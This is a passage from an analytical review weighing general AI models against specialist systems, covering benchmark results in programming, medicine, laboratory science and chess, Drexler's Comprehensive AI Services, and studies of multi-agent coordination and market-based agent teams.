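It isn't clear whether larger models solve the problem. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of training on many languages, found that Spanish helps a model learn Portuguese but English can interfere with Chinese, and that interference is much weaker in larger models. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that interference was worse in a larger model when the training was reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found that the effects of training on one task depended on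 the task, the model family and the model's size, with no universal trade-off between specialising and generalising. Negative transfer is therefore a disadvantage of breadth for some combinations of tasks, but it doesn't show that specialists always win.

### Planning in the worst case

Much of what people mean by "able to do anything" is planning, and Goldfeder and colleagues point out that planning is extremely hard in the worst case. A van with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. For some kinds of planning problem, no known method avoids such an explosion in every case. A specialised system can avoid it by accepting only problems with a helpful structure. If all 20 addresses are on one road, for example, the driver can start at one end and deliver to each address in turn.

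But a general planner can use the same shortcut if it notices that the addresses are on one road. Checking takes a moment, so the specialist's advantage on these deliveries would be small. On deliveries with no helpful structure, the specialist has no shortcut either. Strong AI doesn't have to plan well in every conceivable environment, though the worst case is a good reason to doubt that any system could. Goldfeder and colleagues say that planning isn't impossible in practice. Their argument is strongest where the structure is hard to recognise, because a specialist's designer has already recognised it.

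### Do mixture-of-experts models count as general?

Some large models already combine breadth with specialisation. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain many separate blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each piece of text, such as a word or part of a word, and sends it to the few with the highest scores. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two, each piece uses only a thirty-second of the layer's expert parameters. Developers train the router and experts together, and don't normally assign one expert to law and another to chemistry.

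Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an admission that one set of parameters can't do everything well. They argue that the models seem general but do best because they specialise internally.

That may be partly true, but the design also saves money. It lets a model have a huge number of parameters without using them all on every word, which would be worth doing even if tasks never interfered with one another. So the design's popularity is weak evidence about how serious negative transfer is.

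In comparisons of strong and narrow AI, such a model should count as general even though it has specialised parts, because it is one system that does many kinds of task and its developer trains it as a whole. Its experts also share the rest of the network and usually can't do anything useful alone.

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system that folds both proteins and laundry won't match the protein specialist unless it recovers specialisation internally, for example through routing. That exception makes the prediction hard to refute, because if a broad system did match the specialist, they could say that it must have specialised somewhere inside. They also concede the point that matters most for the quality claim, which is that a single broad system might equal the specialist.

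### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers keep having to learn the "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing power eventually beat methods built around human knowledge of the subject. In a passage quoted by Ebtekar and colleagues, he writes that giving machines our own ideas about how thinking works "does not work in the long run". In computer vision, one of his examples, researchers used to hand-design the features a program should look for in an image, but neural networks that learned their own features from data did much better. Networks with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced those earlier networks.

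Sutton's lesson is about methods, so it doesn't imply that general systems will beat narrow ones, though people sometimes read it that way. A general method can produce a narrow system. DeepMind used one method, AlphaZero, to train separate programs for chess and Go, and each program could play only its own game. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson for this reason. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but they expect the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

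The lesson might still help general systems indirectly. If computing power matters more than expertise, a company has a reason to put most of its computing power into one large model and use it for everything. Whether that model beats a specialised system with the same computing power depends on how much the tasks have in common.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. They define this as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

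This goal is very close to what others call general AI. A system that could learn to beat people at every task they can do would easily qualify as strong AI, so this alternative to AGI is more demanding than many definitions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their goal resembles François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. They differ from him mainly in refusing to call it general and in rejecting human performance as the benchmark. They expect the objection that this is a quarrel about words, and reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. In their view, treating people as the model of generality encourages researchers to imitate people when machines could do much more.

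Suppose an adaptable system spends a day learning to predict protein shapes and forgets how to fold laundry. Its owner could keep a copy from the day before to fold laundry, and use both. People might disagree about whether the result is two specialists or one general system, but they would agree about what it could do.

Some of the dispute is substantive. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how to decide which tasks are useful, and that choice could affect which of two systems counts as the faster learner. It is also unclear whether one model can hold thousands of skills without being worse at each, or whether it's better to create a separate specialist whenever a task comes up.

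The other real disagreement is about how to build such systems. The paper recommends world models, which predict how an action will change a situation and can use those predictions to plan. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models essentially a dead end and that his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. He therefore has a financial interest in the field moving away from today's general language models, while Hassabis, whose company builds them, has an interest in the field continuing to use them.

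## Which does better in practice, a general model or a specialist?

In programming, medicine and laboratory science, the best general models usually outscore the best specialists tested, mostly by less than a factor of two. In chess, specialists are far ahead. The two sides did not have equal budgets in any of these comparisons, and many of the specialists were general models with further training.

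Whether a general model or a specialist does better often depends on which models are compared. A hospital choosing a system needs to compare the best general model with the best specialist. To measure the effect of specialising, a researcher should compare a specialist with the general model it came from.

### Programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for secondary-school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs for each problem. A program that solves only an easier part of a problem, called a subtask, earns some of the points.

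OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi for the 2024 contest and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company trained o1, a general reasoning model, further on difficult programming problems, and its engineers designed a procedure for choosing what to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted 50 from the most promising groups. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without any such procedure, and submitted the 50 programs on which o3 had used the most computation.

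| System | Programs written | Submissions allowed per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 1,024 per problem | 50 | 395.64 |

o3 reached the gold-medal level of about 360 points with the number of submissions that human contestants get, while o1-ioi needed 200 times as many. In training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and use it to check a faster one. This replaced some of what the engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

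But o1-ioi was itself a general model with extra training, and o3 was newer and had much more training. The result shows that a better general model can overtake a specialised version of an older one, but not that o3 would have beaten a specialised version of o3.

More recent specialists have done much better. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained two of NVIDIA's general models, Nano and Ultra, on worked solutions to contest problems. Nano uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, and Ultra uses 55 billion. After the training, Nano scored 48.5% on the 2025 olympiad with one try at each problem, slightly more than Ultra's 45.5% before its own contest training. Three other general models still beat the specialised Nano. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0%. Another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash,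 had written the solutions that Nano was trained on.

Ficek and colleagues also developed a procedure that submits ten programs and uses their scores to write better ones, for up to five rounds. On the 2025 problems, it raised the specialised Ultra's score from 304 points to 502. A version of Ultra adapted for the 2026 contest then scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. It worked under the contestants' time and submission limits but wasn't an official entrant.

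This is an excellent result for a specialist, but it doesn't show whether a leading general model would have done worse with the same procedure. The procedure added almost 200 points on the 2025 problems, about as much as the difference between o1-ioi and o3 in 2024. If only one model used it, a comparison of their scores would mostly measure the procedure's effect.

### Mathematics

Google DeepMind's systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad also became more general. In 2024 the company used AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry specialist, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of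 four and a half hours.

In 2025, a version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of DeepMind's general model Gemini, solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, earning 35 points and a gold medal. It read the problems in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate them, which was the clearest improvement. DeepMind had given this version extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems, so it was a general model with some specialised preparation. The two years' problems also differed, so the seven-point gain is at best a rough measure of progress.

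Leading general models have since gone well beyond olympiad problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems, and the company also used it on the Navier–Stokes proof. These results show that general models can do research mathematics, but to tell whether they do it better than specialists, a specialised system would have to attempt the same problems with similar resources.

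### Medicine

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities in which verified doctors had given advice. Models gained points for including the right recommendations and lost points for harmful ones, based on checklists drawn from the doctors' advice. The general model GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%, while the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%.

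Baichuan M3 also beat several well-known general models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. The result therefore supports only the best general models. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model did the grading, and its scores correlated with doctors' scores at only 0.54.

KMed-31B, a medical model from November 2026, did better than much larger general models on one test, HealthBench Hard, which consists of 1,000 difficult health conversations. It scored 51.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (42.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (36.1%). To make a model that a hospital could run on its own computers, its developers started with Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small general model. They trained separate specialists for tasks such as diagnosis and conversations with patients, and then trained one model to imitate them all.

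KMed-31B did worse on the JAMA Clinical Challenge, which tests the ability to identify the diagnosis or the next step in published cases. It scored 77.9%, against 88.9% for Claude and 87.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemma scored 78.0% before any medical training, so the training greatly improved the model's conversations but not its performance on these cases. Part of the improvement in conversation may also be specific to HealthBench. The developers rewarded KMed-31B for satisfying checklists, and HealthBench also uses checklists. Longer answers tend to satisfy more items, and the scores are not corrected for length.

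Broader comparisons mostly favour the leading general models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. General models took the first seven places on questions with checkable answers, and Baichuan M3 came eighth. On open-ended questions, which only some of the models answered, Baichuan M3 came third, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1.

*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 452 complicated cases that came with scans, laboratory results and other evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct final diagnosis in 63.5% of them, and the best medical model, which has only 7 billion parameters, did so in 37.8%. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, however, the medical models averaged 64.1% and the leading commercial models 60.0%. But these percentages fit a sample of just 13 cases, and if that was the sample, the medical models'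 lead was about half a case per model.

### Laboratory science

For *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. Most require the model to read an image, such as a spectrum or a microscope picture, and draw only conclusions the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science models 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%.

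Han and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in size, training and settings. Four models are also a small sample, and all belong to the Intern series. Few other science models can read images well enough to take the test.

A specialist model did better than much larger general models at predicting scientists' opinions of hypotheses. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent papers. The survey produced thousands of new expert ratings, and the researchers used them to train a 14-billion-parameter model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would prefer. It outperformed leading AI judges by up to 27%. When general models compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with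 the scientists about which was more novel only 53% to 61% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

### Chess

The largest measured gaps are in chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, a model with about 4 billion parameters. It combines a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which processes the board position, with a small language model that uses the network's internal signals to choose a move and explain it. Each model they compared played 32 games against chess engines of various strengths.

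| System | Estimated rating | Odds of QUEEN beating it |
|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 17 to 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 37 to 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 154 to 1 |

Ratings from 32 games are rough. If the rating gap between QUEEN and Gemini were off by up to 100 points in either direction, the odds could be between about 10 to 1 and 31 to 1.

The Leela network inside QUEEN plays better chess on its own than QUEEN does. Its rating is 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026), which implies odds of about 92 to 1 against Gemini. The network reaches this level without searching through possible continuations, as full engines do. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the full Leela engine in April 2026. Those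 ratings come from games between computers and use a different scale, so they can't be compared directly with Gemini's. But a full engine must be further ahead of a general model than the Leela network alone is.

The specialist's lead looks smaller when we count bad moves. Bhaskar and colleagues define a mistake as a move that lowers the player's expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. On 1,000 positions from ordinary games, QUEEN's first move was a mistake 2.9% of the time and Gemini's 11.0%, about 3.8 times as often. A chess game has dozens of moves and one mistake can lose it, so a moderate difference in mistake rates becomes a large difference in results.

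General models still explain chess better. On a scale of 1 to 5, an AI judge gave GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61 and QUEEN 2.76 for how accurately they used chess concepts. Specialising in chess doesn't guarantee strong play either. C1-4B, an earlier chess-trained language model similar in size to QUEEN, lost all 32 of its games.

General models have improved quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the general models tested, o3, played better than the average Chess.com user. In October 2026, Gemini was rated 2201, the level of a strong club player, although that rating is on a different website's scale.

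General models also differ enormously in how well they play chess. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from February 2026 play 40 games against each rival without outside tools. Gemini 3 Pro came out 1,089 rating points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which implies odds of more than 500 to 1. Both are broad models, so breadth can't explain the gap, but differences in how much chess each company included in training might explain it.

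General models have strengths and weaknesses in other fields too. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its capability index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Whether a general model beats a specialist can therefore depend on which general model is used.

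### Proteins and the weather

Specialist models are also the norm in protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories worked out over decades. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from decades of weather records and predicts temperature, wind and other variables across a global grid.

These systems' developers mainly compared them with other methods built for the same job. GraphCast's main comparison, for example, was with a physics simulation run by the European weather centre. Such comparisons show that the specialists are good, but not how far behind a general model would be. A language model can look up a weather forecast or run AlphaFold, but the prediction then comes from the specialist.

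### What specialising does to the same model

In the fields above, researchers mostly compare large general models with smaller specialists. Specialisation looks much better when they compare a specialist with the model it started from.

| Starting model | Specialised version | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | o1-ioi | Rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site | 1673 | 2214 |
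| Nemotron-3-Nano | Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | 2025 informatics olympiad, one try | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | KMed-31B | HealthBench Hard | 23.8% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | Medmarks, average win rate against other models | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Lingshu 7B | MEDSYN, final diagnosis | 33.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Recognising medical jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% |

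Five of the six specialists improved, and two more than doubled their scores. The o1-ioi rating reflects both the extra training and the engineers' selection procedure. The extra training alone raised the rating only to 1807.

The exception is Keng and Sun's *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked a general version and a medically trained version of a small model whether medical terms, shown in context, were jargon. The medically trained version said yes too often. Of the 368 questions that only it got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms it had called jargon. It also did slightly worse at choosing the correct definition of a medical term (74.1% against 76.1%), though that difference is small enough to be chance.

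On Medmarks, Baichuan M3 did better than the general model it came from on open-ended questions, with a win rate of 56.8% against 51.6%, but marginally worse on questions with checkable answers. Like KMed-31B, it seems to have improved at medical conversations but not at exam-style questions.

These tables probably overstate the benefits of specialisation, because developers choose which models to publish and rarely announce one that became worse. But the gains in programming are large enough that selective reporting is unlikely to explain all of them.

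### Is it size, data or language?

Size explains a good part of the general models' lead. Medical training improves small models, but usually not enough to match a much larger general one. MedGemma 27B gained four points on Medmarks from its medical training, but Gemini 3 Pro was still 16 points ahead. Yan and colleagues also attribute the general models' lead on LiveMedBench to size, though they didn't compare general and medical models of equal size.

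Small specialists can beat much larger general models, so size alone doesn't determine which does better. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that QUEEN has about a thousandth as many parameters as the leading models it beat. In programming, Nano with contest training did better than Ultra, which has 18 times as many active parameters but had no contest training. Size seems to matter most when the specialist and the general model have learned from similar material.

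The amount of data in a field is a weaker explanation. Chess has almost unlimited data, and specialists are far ahead. But programming and mathematics also have plenty of practice problems that computers can mark, and general models do very well at both. There were only about 25,000 sets of scientists' ratings, and the specialist still won.

The winning specialists all had training that their general rivals lacked, or had much less of. QUEEN had a chess network and Stockfish's corrections, the hypothesis judge had expert ratings, and KMed-31B had specially written consultations with checklists. This fits the theorem by Ebtekar and colleagues that a rival can beat an ideal general learner only by having information that the learner lacks. It also suggests why general models do so well at programming. Companies train them heavily on it because customers will pay for a model that writes code,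 while few would pay more for one that plays better chess.

If this explanation is right, a specialist's lead can disappear whenever a large company decides the task is worth training for. The lead should last longest where the data are private or where nobody with a large general model has a reason to compete.

The third possible explanation, that language models do badly at tasks that are hard to put into words, can't account for chess on its own, because a chess position is easy to write in a single line of text. With enough of the right training, a language model can play very well. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a version of the language model Llama trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630, far above GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating of about 1750.

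The judgment behind a good move may be hard to put into words. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the Leela network in an early version of QUEEN with a written list of the pieces and their squares, QUEEN's rating fell from 1782 to 514, and it lost every game. The list contained the same information about the position, but not the network's knowledge of which features matter. Even the finished QUEEN is 290 points weaker than the network inside it, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expressing the network's knowledge in language.

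The pattern is similar for medical images. When Chen and colleagues replaced scans and other images with experts' written descriptions of them, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 75.1%. The medical model Lingshu gained more, rising from 36.9% to 54.3%. Difficulty with images therefore lowers the accuracy of both kinds of model and doesn't explain which one does better.

Of the three explanations, size best accounts for the general models' leads in medicine and science, and specialised training best accounts for the exceptions. The difficulty of putting knowledge into words may add to the specialists' lead in chess. No experiment has varied all three separately, so these are judgments based on a few cases.

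### Does any lead reach tenfold?

The next table shows how far apart the best general model and the best specialist were in each direct comparison.

| Task | General model | Specialist | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 informatics olympiad, 50 submissions | o3: 395.64 | o1-ioi: 213 | General model, 1.9 times |
| LiveMedBench | GPT-5.2: 39.2% | Baichuan M3: 25.6% | General model, 1.5 times |
| MEDSYN, final diagnosis | Claude Opus 4.5: 63.5% | HuatuoGPT-Vision: 37.8% | General model, 1.7 times |
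| Science Edge Evaluation | Gemini 4 Argon: 54.9% | Intern-S2 Preview-397B: 29.0% | General model, 1.9 times |
| HealthBench Hard | Claude Opus 5: 42.3% | KMed-31B: 51.5% | Specialist, 1.2 times |
| Mistakes in ordinary chess positions | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11.0% | QUEEN: 2.9% | Specialist, 3.8 times |

A general model can't score ten times as high as a reasonably good specialist on a test, because scores stop at 100%. Baichuan M3 scored 25.6% on LiveMedBench, so a perfect score would be only 3.9 times as high. Odds have no upper limit, but on the science questions Gemini's odds of answering correctly were only about three times those of the best specialist.

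On one measure in programming, a general model does beat a specialist by more than tenfold. The general model o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2724, and the specialist o1-ioi had 2214. Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings, so the difference implies that o3 would win about 19 times as often as it lost. These odds are a reasonable measure of who would win a contest but a poor measure of the benefit of generality, because o3 was also newer and had more training. The ratings also imply that o1-ioi would beat o1, the general model it was built from, by about 22 to 1. Specialising o1 therefore raised its rating at least as much as the later step from o1-ioi to o3.

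Comparing a general model with a weak specialist can easily produce a larger multiple. GPT-5.2 scored 6.6 times as much as MedGemma 27B on LiveMedBench, and Gemini's odds of beating C1-4B, which lost every game, would be almost unlimited. But nobody would choose those specialists for those tasks, so such ratios provide little evidence about the quality claim.

The comparisons also leave out most of the cost. The leading general models usually need far more computation per answer than a small specialist. QUEEN is roughly a thousand times smaller than the models it beat, and KMed-31B can run on a hospital's own hardware. If researchers measured performance per dollar on a single task, specialists would probably hold the tenfold leads more often than general models would.

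## Could many narrow systems together do what a general one does?

A company can use different systems for different work, such as Stockfish for chess, AlphaFold for proteins and another program for invoices. A large enough collection of narrow systems might do everything that strong AI could. Strong AI would then have little or no advantage in the range of tasks it could do, even if it far outperformed each narrow system outside that system's field.

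### General ability as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls a collection of narrow systems working together Comprehensive AI Services. A service is anything an AI system does for a user or for another system, such as translating a letter or designing a spacecraft. Some services coordinate others. Some build new ones by working out what the user wants, designing and training a system, testing it, and improving it after people have used it. General ability belongs to the whole set, which Drexler describes as "a pool of functionality" rather than a thing or an agent.

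His argument that this would match a general system goes roughly as follows:

1. Any job that a general system can do consists of tasks.
2. For each task, the collection has either a suitable service or a service that can build one.
3. Coordinating services divide up the job and combine the results.
4. The collection can therefore do whatever the general system can, apart from any extra cost or delay.

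Drexler says "comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" means the same as "general" in AGI. Anyone who thinks AGI could do something these services couldn't must believe that some of them can't be built or that they couldn't work together.

If he's right, a complete collection of narrow systems could do every task a general AI can. But that collection would itself count as strong AI, so strong AI needn't be a single system. It doesn't follow that today's narrow systems together come close to strong AI, and the step from an incomplete collection to a complete one could still be very large.

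Like the model that only writes sonnets, Drexler's services can use broad knowledge to do a narrow task. He thinks a translation service would benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, so building one might take nearly as much training as building a general model.

His main evidence that dividing the work is efficient comes from human organisations. An organic chemist and a financial manager can train at the same time because neither needs much of what the other is learning, and merging their daily work would achieve little. He also points out that mixture-of-experts models divide even a single task, such as translation, without anyone specifying how. In 2019 he found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge.

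### Many small pieces or one large one?

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument about AI progress in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008. He argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements by many different people, and that a capable mind is likewise a large collection of useful tools and knowledge. On this view, no single discovery would put one system far ahead of everything else.

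Foundation models, which developers train once and adapt to many tasks, are the obvious objection. A single training run now produces a model that can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, whereas Hanson's view would suggest a separate effort for each of these abilities.

Hanson's defenders can answer that foundation models improved through many small changes to their data, training methods and chips, and that several companies have models of similar quality. This is a good argument against one company getting far ahead, but a weaker one against one system replacing many, because a model built through many small improvements can still do many different jobs.

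Drexler reconsidered his account in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought it still described how people develop and use AI fairly well, but he admitted that he had expected separate systems to provide separate services. He had also argued that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and he now thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument. He added that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and he expected the best general products to use several models. Systems would still divide the work, as he had proposed, but they may all have started as the same general model.

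### If every ability existed separately, what would be missing?

The forum essay *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* proposes a "subtraction test": if we had all the specific abilities that people expect from AGI, but each in its own narrow model, would we lose anything of value? It observes that most arguments for generality are really arguments for particular abilities, such as solving mathematical problems or automating research. It argues that even adaptability and transfer are specific abilities.

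But a company can't build a narrow model for adaptability, as it can for translation and the other items on that list, because adaptability is the ability to acquire other skills. A model that had it would soon be able to do many things, so it wouldn't be narrow. A collection of only narrow models would therefore lack adaptability and couldn't do anything new.

Even if a collection of narrow models could do a fixed list of tasks very well, it would need at least three more abilities to match a general one: choosing the right model for each request, moving from familiar problems to new ones, and coordinating models on jobs that require several of them.

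Choosing may be the easiest. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a list of numbers, called a vector, and sending each task to the service whose vector points in the most similar direction. With two numbers, the usual measure of similarity is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

For example, suppose the first number stands for translation and the second for medicine, and a request to translate a hospital leaflet is (4, 3). A general translation service at (5, 0) has a similarity of 0.8, a diagnosis service at (0, 5) has 0.6, and a medical translation service at (4, 4) has 0.99, so the request goes to the medical translation service. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers and learn them from data. Drexler cites a search method that finds the 100 closest matches among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds. The retailer Alibaba used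 this method to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

Turning a request into the right numbers is harder. Someone who writes "my mother can't read what the hospital gave her" might need a translation, larger print or an explanation of medical terms. Working out which of these she needs requires a broad understanding of language and of people's lives, so the part of the collection that reads requests would probably have to be fairly general.

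A general system might have its largest advantage in moving on to new problems. The essay compares system A, with 1,000 abilities and no transfer between them, to system B, with only 100 abilities that it can extend to slightly unfamiliar tasks. System B could become far more powerful if it can repeat this, using each new ability to reach the next. Suppose each round of learning adds 10% to the number of things it can do (the numbers are invented). It will overtake system A after 25 rounds and keep improving. But if the first round adds 10 abilities and each later round adds half as many as the one before, system B will never get past 120, and system A will stay far ahead.

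The comparison between A and B therefore depends on whether transfer continues from step to step or fades. Drexler's services could also form such a chain, since one service could build another whenever no existing service covered a task. He expected building a new service to be slower and more expensive than using an existing one, and expected the largest gaps in coverage to require something close to a full research programme.

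### The cost of coordination

When several systems work on the same job, they have to share information about what they have done. If every system connects to every other, 10 systems need 45 connections and 50 systems need 1,225. Adding a coordinator reduces the 1,225 to 50, but all the information then has to pass through the coordinator.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations. These agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks step by step. The tasks included financial analysis, web browsing, programming and planning in a game. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so a larger team had less for each member.

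| Task | Change in performance compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing, with agents talking directly to each other | +9.2% |
| Planning, depending on how the team was organised | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can look up revenue while another looks up costs. A long plan is harder to divide because each step depends on the earlier ones. A single agent has the whole history in its memory, but a team has to compress it into messages and loses details. Teams also amplified errors, by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

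Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks alone. This tendency is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results. If it holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as general models improve.

More recent work suggests that good organisation can reduce this overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The study found that efficiency doesn't rise in proportion to the number of agents, but that a team organised like a surgeon and assistants can keep the overhead under control.

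The agents in the study by Kim and colleagues were all general language models, so the study measured the drawbacks of dividing work but not the full benefit of using specialists. Narrow systems might do better because each would be excellent at its part, or worse because most couldn't communicate with the others. How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the world's work resembles financial analysis and how much resembles making a long plan.

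### A market of specialists

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to coordinate agents without anyone in charge. At each step of a task, every agent checks whether it should respond to the situation. The agents that qualify enter an auction, each with a bid that was fixed when it joined the group, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its own action earns.

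Suppose three agents answer a question about a company's profits, and the reward for a correct answer is 10 (again, the numbers are invented).

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2, to the system | 3, from the calculator | 1 |
| Calculator | 3, to the searcher | 5, from the writer | 2 |
| Writer | 5, to the calculator | 10, as the reward | 5 |

The searcher makes a profit even though it never receives the reward, because it left the problem in a state that another agent would pay to take over. If the answer is wrong, the writer loses 5. Agents also pay a regular rent. Those that run out of money disappear, and modified copies of the rich ones join the market. A newcomer bids slightly more than every rival in the first auction it can enter, so each new agent gets at least one try.

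On a set of financial research questions, the market averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools. On mathematics problems, the market averaged 43.9%, below a single agent's 51.9%, and it comes out ahead only if its best run, at 57.0%, is used for the comparison.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether a generalist would take over. They took a market of agents that each had one tool for answering financial questions and added an agent that had all four. The generalist multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The specialists' instructions had become more precise, while the generalist had accumulated broad advice about being careful. The agent that searched company filings, for example, learned to check the financial year and not to confuse a division's figures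 with the whole company's.

This is evidence that narrow roles are useful, but not that narrow systems are, because every agent in a given market ran on the same general language model and differed only in its instructions and tools. Removing that model would leave only a search of company filings, a web search, a page reader and a document store, with nothing to operate them.

An experiment on chip design helps to separate the effect of using a general agent from the effect of dividing the work among several. The task was to arrange calculations on a chip so as to minimise a combined measure of energy and time. DOSA, a specialised method, averaged 80.2 on this measure, a single general agent 43.1 and the market of several agents 39.3. Switching from DOSA to the single general agent reduced the figure by 46%, and dividing the work reduced it by only a further 9%.

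The division of labour also shrank in some cases as the agents improved. Early in a run on scientific questions, one successful answer took ten steps, three of them by agents that checked others' work. Later, the main reasoning agent had learned to check its own work, and one perfect answer took three steps. Other questions still needed long chains of steps, so specialisation didn't disappear.

### Microsoft's panel of AI doctors

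Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, also looks like a team of specialists, but general language models fill every role. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes it as a virtual panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis. The members propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests to order. The design isn't tied to any particular model.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very difficult cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Those figures don't show how much the panel adds, because the model behind it might do just as well alone.

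An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), did make that comparison, with OpenAI's general model o3. The costs are estimates for the medical care.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, more accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel eliminated about a third of o3's errors at similar cost. It could also match o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost, probably because a panel member has to justify each test. These gains are worthwhile, but o3 already made most of the correct diagnoses without the panel. The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, compared with about 7 for o3. This suggests that weaker models benefit more, as Kim and colleagues found with other kinds of team.

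### When a general model uses narrow tools

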